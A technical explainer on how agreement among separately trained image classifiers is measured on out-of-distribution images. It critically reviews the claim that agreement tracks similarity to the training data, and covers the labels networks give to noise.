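# Agreement among image classifiers on out-of-distribution images, and how it relates to similarity with the training data

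## What agreement between classifiers means and how it is measured

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training tunes the weights on labelled pictures until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. A second network trained from scratch on the same pictures has about the same accuracy but labels some pictures differently. Agreement is the rate at which such networks give a picture the same label.

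Measuring agreement doesn't require correct labels, so researchers can compute it even for images that have none. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) measured agreement among 27 networks on several kinds of unfamiliar images, and found more agreement on sets of images that more closely resembled the training images. If that relation holds widely, anyone with several classifiers can use low agreement as a simple warning that incoming images no longer resemble the training images. But "agreement", "resemblance" and "unfamiliar" each have more than one technical meaning, and the result can depend on which is used.

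### From picture to label

For each picture, a classifier with $K$ categories computes $K$ raw scores $v_1,\dots,v_K$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{v_j}}$$

The top label is the category with the largest $p_k$. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with about 1.2 million training photographs, $K$ is 1,000. The probabilities sum to one for every input, and there is no "none of these" category. An ImageNet classifier therefore gives a top label to any image, even an X-ray or television static.

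Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step takes a small random batch of pictures, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The starting weights and the order of the batches are random, and often so are the crops or flips applied to the pictures.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, separated these causes by training a small network five times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. With nothing held fixed, two runs disagreed on about 8% of test pictures. Using the same starting weights cut this to 5.7%, while using the same order of training pictures made almost no difference by itself. Fixing both eliminated disagreement on a CPU but left 3.7% on a GPU, where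 computations do not repeat exactly.

Very small changes during training can cause these differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training, copied a network partway through, altered the copy and trained both versions identically from there. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the two versions to different solutions, but a change that small no longer had this effect later in training.

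Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared training runs on ImageNet that each reached about 76% accuracy. Pairs of runs disagreed on 15% of test pictures, with disagreement on about 6% of correctly classified pictures and 45% of misclassified ones. A set of networks like these, trained for the same task and usually differing only in the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices), is called an ensemble.

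### Three ways for a picture to be unfamiliar

The training distribution is the source of the training images. New images from that source are in-distribution, which in practice means a test set that the collectors held back. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different source, and a distribution shift is a change of source between training and use. These broad definitions cover at least three situations that have little in common.

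Sometimes the images change but the categories stay the same, as when dogs are photographed at night, in fog or through a dirty lens. This is called covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs that does not affect the relation between input and label. Each image still has a correct label, so both accuracy and agreement are meaningful.

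Semantic shift means that images come from new categories, so no label on the classifier's list is right. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle shown to a system with no bicycle category. It treats semantic and covariate shift as separate axes, so an image can show both. In *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), ImageNet classifiers scattered microscopy images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, across many unrelated labels. Scatter differs from disagreement because it concerns the labels that one network gives to many images. Two networks could scatter the same images identically and so agree perfectly.

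Some inputs, such as random noise, are hardly pictures. Noise has no object to name and none of the edges, surfaces and lighting that photographs share. It fits neither technical term well, though benchmarks often include it among the OOD sets.

Papers differ in what they call out-of-distribution (OOD). *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) notes that the literature agrees on counting semantic shift as OOD but has no consensus on covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark, uses the narrow sense. Its formal definition counts a distribution as OOD if that distribution puts its probability on picture-label pairs that have almost none under the reference distribution. For a classifier of animals, a car is therefore OOD, but a blurry dog is in-distribution because "dog" is one of the classes. *Agreement-on-the-Line*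 (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the broad sense, applying "OOD" to fogged and re-collected pictures of familiar categories. The broad sense is more useful for comparing agreement across every kind of picture, as long as each comparison specifies the kind of shift.

### Counting agreement

Take $N$ classifiers $f_1,\dots,f_N$ and a picture $x$. The agreement score of Hacohen and colleagues is the largest fraction of classifiers that give $x$ the same label, right or wrong:

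$$a(x) = \max_{k}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)=k]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. True-positive agreement instead counts only the classifiers that give the correct label $y$:

$$\mathrm{TPa}(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)=y]$$

True-positive agreement is the average accuracy of the ensemble's networks on one image. If all 27 networks label a wolf "husky", the agreement score is 1 and true-positive agreement is 0. Images of new categories and noise images have no correct label $y$, so only the agreement score can be computed for them.

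Pairwise agreement takes two classifiers and a whole dataset of $M$ pictures. Baek and colleagues define it as the fraction of pictures that receive the same label from both:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(f,g) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j)=g(x_j)]$$

Other authors report one minus this number under the names "disagreement" or "churn".

To compare the agreement score with pairwise agreement, one can also count agreeing pairs on a single picture. If $n_k$ of the $N$ classifiers output label $k$, the share of pairs that agree is

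$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

and the average of this share over a dataset equals the average pairwise agreement over all pairs in the ensemble.

Two images can have the same agreement score but different shares of agreeing pairs. Suppose 14 of 27 classifiers label a picture "tabby" and the other 13 all label it "lynx". The agreement score is 14/27, or 0.52. The score is still 0.52 if those 13 each output a different label. Of the 351 possible pairs, 91 agree on "tabby" and 78 on "lynx" in the first case, a share of 0.48. In the second case only the 91 "tabby" pairs agree, a share of 0.26. If a study reports only the agreement score, readers cannot tell whether the classifiers were split between two similar cats or about half of them were labelling almost at random.

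*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, covers several other group measures. One is label entropy, the entropy of the ensemble's label counts. It does separate the two cases, with a value of about 0.69 for the two-way split and 1.93 for the scattered one. According to the survey, similarity between pairs does not imply similarity across a whole group.

### What agreement to expect from nothing

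Whether an agreement score of 0.3 is low depends on the score classifiers would get if their labels had nothing to do with the image.

The chance baseline assumes that every classifier picks uniformly at random. Two such classifiers with 1,000 categories agree on one picture in a thousand. For the agreement score of a group the floor is higher, because the largest fraction can never fall below $1/N$. With 27 random labellers, the probability that all the labels differ is

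$$\prod_{i=0}^{26}\left(1-\frac{i}{1000}\right)\approx 0.70$$

so about 70% of the time the score is 1/27, or 0.037. Nearly all the rest of the time exactly two labels coincide somewhere and the score is 2/27. The average comes to about 0.048.

Networks can easily beat this baseline, and doing so proves little, because they do not spread their labels evenly over strange inputs. Suppose each of 27 networks labeled 40% of all noise images "jellyfish" and spread its remaining labels evenly over the other classes, without using any information from the individual images. Their average agreement score would still be about 0.40, which is about eight times the chance score.

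The label-frequency baseline deals with this. It assumes that each classifier draws its labels independently, but with the frequencies it actually shows on that dataset. If two classifiers output label $k$ on $m_k$ and $m'_k$ of the $M$ pictures, their expected agreement is

$$p_e = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\,m'_k$$

In the jellyfish example $p_e$ is 0.16, against 0.001 under the chance baseline. Cohen's kappa, a statistic first developed for comparing human raters, expresses observed agreement $p_o$ relative to this expectation:

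$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected from the label frequencies alone. In the example, an observed agreement of 0.30 gives a kappa of only 0.17. The choice between the two baselines changes what is measured, however. A shared habit of labelling noise "jellyfish" is itself a similarity between the networks, but the label-frequency baseline subtracts it, leaving only agreement that depends on the individual picture.

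When images have correct labels, accuracy also produces agreement. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two classifiers can never disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) therefore measures similarity between language models relative to the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. If the two ImageNet runs with 76% accuracy made their mistakes independently, they would be expected to agree on between 58% and 64% of pictures. They actually agreed on 85%, so accuracy alone does not explain their agreement, at least on in-distribution pictures. This correction cannot be made for noise or new categories, where accuracy is undefined.

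### Same label, same probabilities?

All the measures so far compare only the top labels and ignore the probabilities behind them, which can exaggerate a difference. For example, suppose one network outputs (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) over three categories and another outputs (0.33, 0.34, 0.33). Their top labels differ, so their agreement on this image is zero, even though their outputs are almost identical and both nearly uniform.

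Measures built on entropy keep that information. The entropy of a set of probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is zero when one category has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all categories are equally likely. Write $p^{(i)}$ for the output of classifier $i$ and $\bar p$ for the average output of the ensemble. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(p^{(i)}\big)}_{\text{average entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

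Average entropy is the mean uncertainty of the individual classifiers. Subtracting it from the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction gives mutual information, which measures how far the classifiers' probabilities differ from one another. Mutual information also equals the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, from each classifier's output to the ensemble average (Xia and Bouganis, 2022, *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

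Three pairs of outputs show how labels and probabilities can part company (entropies in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

| First network | Second network | Same label? | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | No | 1.10 | below 0.0001 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | No | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Yes | 0.60 | 0.23 |

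Mutual information between two networks cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The networks in the middle row come close to this limit because they confidently predict different labels. The bottom pair has far more mutual information than the top pair, even though only the bottom pair agrees on the label.

Total entropy is at most $\ln K$, so mutual information is at most $\ln K$ minus the members' average entropy. If an unfamiliar image makes every member very unsure, mutual information must be low, even though the members' top labels may differ widely. So an image can have both low agreement and low mutual information, which matters when judging whether mutual information works as a detector.

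Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested whether label disagreements on standard test sets are mostly near-ties like the top row. They used a softened measure that compares whole probability vectors and found that the probabilities also differed substantially between runs, so near-ties do not explain most of the disagreement on in-distribution images. This may not hold for noise.

Researchers often attribute each term to a different source of uncertainty. In the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), average entropy captures aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the data) and mutual information captures epistemic uncertainty (what the model has not learned). However, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises work showing that mutual information lacks properties one would want from a measure of ignorance,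 such as peaking when ignorance is complete. The decomposition is an exact description of how far an ensemble's outputs differ, whether or not its terms measure these two kinds of uncertainty.

### How similar are two sets of pictures?

A claim that agreement rises with similarity to the training data also needs a measure of similarity. Comparing raw pixels is nearly useless, since shifting a photograph sideways changes most of them. The usual approach feeds both sets through a trained network and records the activations in its second-to-last layer, the features. The Fréchet distance then compares the features of the two sets through their means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$:

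$$d = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. When the features come from Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, the result is called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

Some evidence suggests that classifiers become less accurate as this distance grows. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) made thousands of altered test sets by swapping backgrounds and applying changes such as rotation and recolouring. They then used the classifier's own features to measure each set's distance from the training set. Distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91, both for digits and for natural images. However, all the test sets kept the original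 categories, and Deng and Zheng measured accuracy rather than agreement.

The Fréchet distance has well-documented weaknesses. Its estimate from a finite sample is biased, and according to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026), the bias can differ enough between generative models to reverse their ranking. The formula also assumes that the features are normally distributed, but *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) reports that Inception features of standard datasets fail tests of normality. The same paper adds that a single number does not show where in feature space two sets differ. If the features come from the classifiers under study, the distance measures similarity as those networks encode it, so a correlation with their behaviour is less surprising.

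The alternative is to train a discriminator, a second classifier that learns to tell the two sets apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) mixes equal numbers of pictures from both sets, labels each with its origin, trains the discriminator on part of the mixture and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the sets share a distribution, accuracy should be near 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ held-out pictures. For 1,000 held-out pictures, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 51% could easily arise by chance, while 60% is strong evidence that the sets differ.

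A discriminator's accuracy is a poor measure of how much two image sets differ when it is close to chance or close to 100%. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set for CIFAR-10, built to match the original. The best discriminator reached 53.1%, which was not clearly above chance, yet ordinary classifiers were noticeably less accurate on the new images. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), discriminators separated real from generated images with over 98% accuracy in most cases. They could hardly do much better at separating real images from pure noise, so accuracy this high shows that two sets differ but not by how much.

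Both methods compare whole sets of images, whereas the agreement score is calculated for each image. A correlation across a few datasets therefore does not guarantee that, within one dataset, classifiers disagree more on images that are less similar to the training data.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers test whether agreement can identify individual OOD pictures by converting it into a suspicion score, such as one minus the agreement score, and flagging every picture above a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD picture gets a higher suspicion score than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. Chance performance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. Ties are common with agreement scores because 27 classifiers can produce at most 27 different values.

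FPR@95 is the share of OOD pictures that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution pictures, so lower is better. AUROC and FPR@95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, a simple single-network baseline averaged an AUROC of 84% and an FPR@95 of 67%.

Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive when they compute FPR@95. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their figure is the share of in-distribution images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, but FPR@95 values from papers that choose differently are not comparable.

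## The experiment that ranked four kinds of image by agreement

Hacohen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether separately trained networks learn the same data in the same order. To find out, they trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. They then measured how much the trained networks agreed on images from other sources. This comparison, which suggested low agreement as a warning sign, takes up only one paragraph and one figure in their paper.

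### Four sets of images and a random baseline

The experiment used four kinds of image. One was noise, made by sampling every pixel from a normal distribution. Another came from StyleGAN, a generative model trained on ImageNet to produce new images resembling those in the dataset. The other two were photographs from Indoor Scene Recognition, a 2009 dataset of rooms and other interiors, and images from the ImageNet test set.

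The figure has a histogram of agreement scores for each set of images. An image's score is the largest fraction of the 27 networks that give it the same label. An extra histogram shows the scores for independent classifiers that label at random, which would nearly all be 1/27 or 2/27.

Agreement was above this random baseline for noise, higher for StyleGAN images, higher still for indoor photographs, and highest for the ImageNet test set. The text gives no averages for the histograms, so this ranking is based on their visible shapes.

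A rough figure for the test set is possible, though. If a fraction $q_k$ of the networks give an image label $k$, then

$$\max_k q_k \;\ge\; \sum_k q_k^2,$$

and the right-hand side is almost exactly the share of pairs that agree. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that pairs of ImageNet networks with 76% accuracy agree on 85% of test pictures. ResNet-50 has the same accuracy, so if its copies agree equally often, their average agreement score on the test set is at least 0.85. Random labelling gives about 0.05.

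Hacohen and colleagues concluded that classifiers agree more when images are more natural and when their distribution is closer to that of the training images. The caption in the published version instead refers to sets whose "image statistics" are more similar to the training data. The researchers suggested that the effect might be useful for novelty detection (recognizing inputs unlike the training data), but left this for future work.

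### Networks learn images in a shared order

The paper's main result concerns true-positive agreement, the fraction of networks that label an image correctly. Suppose each of 27 networks were right on 76% of images, independently of the others. The scores would then cluster around 0.76 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times 0.24}{27}}\approx 0.08,$$

and all 27 networks would be right on only $0.76^{27}$ of the images, or about 6 in 10,000.

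The real networks behaved very differently. On most images, nearly all of them were right or nearly all were wrong, so the histogram had one peak near 0 and another near 1. Before training, the scores clustered around chance. After a few passes through the training data, and often after just one, the networks all got the same small group of images right and the rest wrong. As training continued, images moved from the lower peak to the upper one, and a network rarely went back to misclassifying an image it had learned.

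To compare learning orders, Hacohen and colleagues averaged each image's true-positive agreement over several stages of training. They called the result the accessibility score, and images that networks learn early score high on it. They then correlated these scores between groups of networks:

| Groups compared | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks | ImageNet | 0.99 |
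| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| VGG-19 and a reduced VGG | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 |
| VGG-19 and a reduced VGG | CIFAR-100 | 0.78 |

The correlation was 0.87 even though AlexNet is a much weaker classifier, with an error rate of 45% against 24% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Networks whose layers perform only linear operations also learned images in a shared order, so the effect does not depend on the non-linear steps that give neural networks most of their power.

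The learning order does not depend on the particular training images either. Hacohen and colleagues divided the training set of Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, into 60 parts of 1,000 images. They trained a group of networks on each part and compared the groups on the common test set. The correlation between the groups' learning orders was almost perfect.

These results give reason to expect agreement on new images from the training distribution. They don't predict what happens on images from other sources, so the four-set comparison was worth making. Hacohen and colleagues also somewhat overstate agreement on familiar images. They write that the models classify examples in almost the same way even when they are wrong, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that pairs of runs disagreed on 45% of misclassified test pictures.

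### Where the shared order breaks down

Hacohen and colleagues found a shared order in every real dataset they tried, so they built artificial ones to look for exceptions. One consisted of Gabor patches (small images of blurred stripes) in 12 overlapping classes that differed in colour and orientation. A hundred small networks learned this task, but the distribution of their true-positive agreement had a single broad peak that moved slowly towards 1. Two peaks partly reappeared on the test images only at the end of training.

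Another dataset had no visual structure. Each image consisted of 3,072 random values with a standard deviation of 1. The values had a mean of 0 in one class and 0.1 in the other, so a single value gave almost no information about the class. A hundred networks trained on these images agreed about as much as independent classifiers of the same accuracy would.

In a third test, the images were real but the labels were not. Hacohen and colleagues took 2,500 pictures of small mammals in five classes and shuffled the labels. The networks memorised every training label but did no better than chance on test images. To measure how two-peaked the agreement scores were, the paper uses the quantity

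$$\text{kurtosis} - \text{skewness}^2 - 1,$$

which is 0 when all the scores sit at two values and 2 for a normal distribution. With shuffled labels it never fell below 1.07 on training images or 1.35 on test images. With the true labels, the same kind of network never went above 0.22.

The last two tests show that similarity to the training images is not enough to produce agreement. Their test images came from the same source as the training images, so they were as similar to the training data as new images can be, yet the networks agreed no more than independent classifiers would. Agreement also requires some structure in the images and labels that leads separately trained networks to similar solutions.

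Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2022), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, dispute the result for shuffled labels. They trained five networks at a time and used a stricter measure:

$$\frac{\text{images that all the networks classify correctly}}{\text{images that at least one network classifies correctly}}$$

They confirmed that networks trained with true labels share a learning order across batch sizes and four architectures. They also reported agreement on CIFAR-10 with randomised labels.

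The two findings may not conflict, because their baselines differ. For random labels, Pliushch and colleagues compare agreement with the lowest value that the networks' accuracy allows, which is 1 minus the sum of their error rates, or 0 if that is negative. Independent networks easily exceed this bound. For example, five independent networks with 80% accuracy would all be right on $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the images, but the bound is 0 because their error rates add up to 100%. Agreement above the bound is thus weak evidence of a shared order. In their appendix, they also find more agreement than expected from independent networks, but their plots of this comparison are for networks trained on true labels.

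The shared order might still come from the dataset, if some images are easier for any learning method. To check this, Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost, a method that adds simple classifiers one at a time, on CIFAR-10. Its learning order correlated at only 0.35 with that of neural networks. The correlation fell to 0.05 when AdaBoost used features from a trained network instead of raw pixels, even though its accuracy rose sharply. They concluded that the order comes from the combination of neural networks and real data. But an earlier draft reported a correlation of 0.83 between AdaBoost and networks on the small-mammals pictures, so the size of the difference probably depends on the dataset and on how one measures difficulty.

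### What else differs between the four sets

The four-set comparison is much weaker evidence than the work on learning order, which Hacohen and colleagues repeated on many datasets and architectures. The comparison used only one architecture and one training set. It also has only four data points for relating similarity to agreement, however many images each set contains, because similarity is a property of a whole set.

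The experiment also has no numerical measure of similarity to the training data. Hacohen and colleagues ordered the sets by judgement, though they could have computed a Fréchet distance or trained a discriminator for each one. Where they placed the noise and the test set is uncontroversial, but the order of the two sets in between is open to dispute. StyleGAN's training pushes its output towards the ImageNet distribution, whereas Indoor Scene Recognition was a separate project with its own categories, so one could reasonably expect the generated images to be more similar to the training data.

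But generated images can differ from photographs in ways that are hard to see. When *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* combined 1.28 million images from a newer generator with the ImageNet training set, discriminators told the two apart with 100% accuracy. So the order of the middle two sets depends on how similarity to ImageNet is measured. If the StyleGAN images are closer to ImageNet, the experiment's result supports the claim about naturalness and counts against the claim about similarity.

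At least two other properties change along the ranking:

| Image set | Photographs? | Do the images show ImageNet categories? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | No | No |
| StyleGAN images | No | Imitations of them |
| Indoor scenes | Yes | Some do |
| ImageNet test set | Yes | All do |

The last column matters because accuracy produces agreement. The agreement score takes the most popular label, so it can never be lower than the fraction of networks that choose the correct one. Averaged over a dataset, this gives

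$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} a(x_j)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{TPa}(x_j,y_j)=\text{average accuracy}.$$

For ResNet-50 on the ImageNet test set, the average agreement score must therefore be at least 0.76. For noise, the only guaranteed minimum is 1/27. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) similarly found that two classifiers trained on separate data from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 agreed about as often as each was correct. The test set's first place mostly shows that the networks had learned their task. The other three sets can be ordered in only six ways, so a random guess at their order would be right one time in six.

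Accuracy may also have raised agreement on the indoor photographs. Some classes in the outside test sets occur in the training data, although Hacohen and colleagues state that none do. ImageNet and Indoor Scene Recognition both have categories for bakeries, libraries, greenhouses, restaurants and toy shops. Many other interiors contain desks or dining tables, which are also ImageNet categories. Networks can agree on such photographs simply because they recognise what is there. A fairer test of similarity would leave these images out, or at least report them separately.

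The four kinds of image also differ in how they were produced and processed. Lenses, cameras and file compression leave regularities in the pixels of the two sets of photographs that random noise lacks. StyleGAN images have their own regularities, some inherited from the photographs used to train the model. Resizing and cropping can change these fine details further. Any of these differences might affect how networks respond, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from the effect of what an image shows.

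The networks could exceed the random baseline on noise just by predicting the same few labels often. The figure does not include the label-frequency baseline, which would remove that effect.

The experiment also does not show that agreement would work as a detector of unfamiliar images. Hacohen and colleagues did not set a threshold or report an error rate. Two sets can have clearly different averages while many of their individual scores overlap, and the networks disagree about many ordinary ImageNet photographs, especially those they get wrong. A detector based on agreement would flag some of these familiar images along with the unfamiliar ones.

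### Image statistics within a single dataset

If agreement depends on image statistics, as the caption suggests, it should be possible to find out which ones. Pliushch and colleagues tried this within four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Pascal (photographs of everyday scenes, often with several objects) and KTH-TIPS2b (close-up photographs of materials). They chose four measures of how busy an image is:

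- the number of separate regions that a segmentation algorithm finds in it
- the total strength of its edges
- its entropy, which here means how unpredictable the brightness is within small windows
- the share of spatial frequencies needed to reconstruct it almost perfectly

After each pass through the training data, they averaged each measure over the images that all five networks classified correctly. They then correlated that average with the level of agreement over the course of training. A positive correlation means the networks agreed on simple images first and busier ones later.

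On Pascal, the correlation between agreement and entropy was 0.88 for DenseNet-type networks. These networks were also earlier to learn images with large objects, few objects and few regions. In a second run with ResNet-50, agreement correlated with entropy (0.84) and the number of regions (0.88), but not with spatial frequencies.

On the material photographs the direction reversed, and networks agreed on busier images first. Pliushch and colleagues found a small effect in the same direction on ImageNet and a marginal one on CIFAR-10. They suggest that networks rely heavily on texture, which would favour busy images in both ImageNet and the material photographs. Pascal may differ because its objects are often off-centre and surrounded by background. None of the four measures predicts agreement in the same way across datasets, which is a problem for any simple rule that links agreement to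 how an image looks.

The high correlations are also less impressive than they seem. Agreement rises during training, so anything else that drifts steadily in one direction will correlate strongly with it, even if the drift is tiny. For example, the average number of objects in the agreed Pascal images rose only from 1.1 to 1.4. In a test on CIFAR-10, agreement had a correlation of −0.61 with how uncertain people were about the images, but average uncertainty stayed between about 0.21 and 0.23 bits. Some drift is also unavoidable, because as the group of agreed images grows towards the whole dataset, its average must approach the dataset's average. A more direct test would compare early-learned and late-learned images one by one.

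Pliushch and colleagues studied images from the same datasets that their networks were trained on, and left unfamiliar test sets for later work. Their study therefore supports the shared learning order but does not test the ranking of the four sets. No one appears to have published a replication of the four-set comparison. In an appendix, Pliushch and colleagues propose generating images with chosen statistics and changing one statistic at a time. This design could be used in the four-set comparison to separate the effect of naturalness from the effects of image processing and the presence of familiar categories.

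## What classifiers do with noise and scrambled images

In the four-set comparison, the 27 networks agreed least on noise, though still more than random labellers would. This can happen because, as later experiments on noise show, a trained network often gives nearly all noise images the same label. Agreement then depends mostly on how many networks happen to share that label.

### One label for nearly all noise

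Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and mapped the labels the networks gave. Each map showed the plane through three images in pixel space, with every point coloured by its label. Maps made from three photographs had several regions with clear borders. When the three images were uniform noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely, the maps were almost a single colour.

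Different networks gave the noise different labels. DenseNet, which uses filters that scan small areas of a picture, labelled all of it "bird". A vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another, labelled it "frog" or "automobile".

Somepalli and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs, which keeps the colours but removes the edges and shapes. Again, the maps were nearly uniform and each network used only a few labels, whatever the original photographs showed.

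Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, counted the labels. They used Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training data, with 100 images for the CIFAR-10 networks and 1,000 for the ImageNet networks:

| Training data | Network | Most frequent label | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | cat, 100% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet-110 | cat, 95% | bird, 5% |
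| CIFAR-10 | DIA-ResNet-164 | cat, 77% | bird, 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | bird, 100% | none |
| ImageNet | BN-Inception | chain mail, 99.3% | prayer rug, 0.3% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | doormat, 98.9% | sandbar, 1.0% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | prayer rug, 93.6% | chain mail, 6.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | window screen, 78.8% | jean, 13.7% |

The ImageNet labels that the networks assign most often are all for things with a fine, repeated texture. Menn and colleagues suggest that networks default to categories made of basic patterns, such as grids, when they find nothing else in an image. For CIFAR-10, they suggest that the networks default to cats and birds because these appear in so many poses. They did not test either idea.

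A network's top label for noise can have a low probability. In *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), the network Inception-v4 classified 100 noise images. The label with the highest average probability was "kite", at only 8.4%, followed by "envelope" at 3.1%. Noise with more structure can also get many different labels. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), ResNet-152 classified a million images made by combining wavelets, which are small striped patches, and used just over half of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The images were much smaller than those the network was trained on, which may have affected the result.

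### Why the output barely changes

Somepalli and colleagues argue that near-constant output on noise is inevitable for any network that varies smoothly with its input. They support this with a lemma about a single output $f(x)$, such as the probability of "bird". The image $x$ has $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $f(x)$ is also between 0 and 1. The lemma assumes that for any two images $x$ and $y$,

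$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le \frac{L}{\sqrt n}\,\lVert x-y\rVert .$$

Here $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is the straight-line distance between the images. The largest possible distance is $\sqrt n$, between an all-black image and an all-white one. The smoothness constant $L$ limits how fast the output can change. With $L=10$, two images must be at least $\sqrt n/10$ apart for the output to be 0 on one and 1 on the other.

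Let $\bar f$ be the median output over all possible images and $t$ a tolerance. According to the lemma, the output for a uniform-noise image is within $t$ of $\bar f$ with probability at least

$$1-\frac{L}{\pi t\sqrt n}\,e^{-2\pi n t^2/L^2}.$$

The argument for this result uses geometry as well as smoothness. Two random noise images are typically about $0.41\sqrt n$ apart, so with $L=10$ the smoothness assumption alone would allow one output to be 0 and the other 1.

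Because $\bar f$ is the median output, the set $A$ of all images whose output is at most $\bar f$ fills at least half of the space of possible images. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove that the images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of such a set fill at least a fraction $\Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)$ of the space, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This fraction is 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.93$, which is far less than $\sqrt n$ when an image has thousands of pixel values.

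Now set $\varepsilon = t\sqrt n/L$. By the smoothness assumption, any image within this distance of $A$ has an output of at most $\bar f+t$. The same argument for the images with outputs of at least $\bar f$ gives the lower limit, $\bar f-t$. Combining the two, the output is within $t$ of the median with probability at least

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\;t\sqrt n}{L}\right)-1 .$$

The lemma replaces $\Phi$ with a simpler approximation that contains an error. Shafahi and colleagues use a tail formula for $e^{-s^2}$, but the normal distribution involves $e^{-s^2/2}$. The exponent should therefore contain $-\pi$ instead of $-2\pi$, as it does in the last line of Somepalli and colleagues' proof. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, with $L=10$ and $t=0.1$, the printed formula gives about 92%, the corrected one gives 78%, and using $\Phi$ directly gives 84%. For a typical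 ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values, all three are practically 100%.

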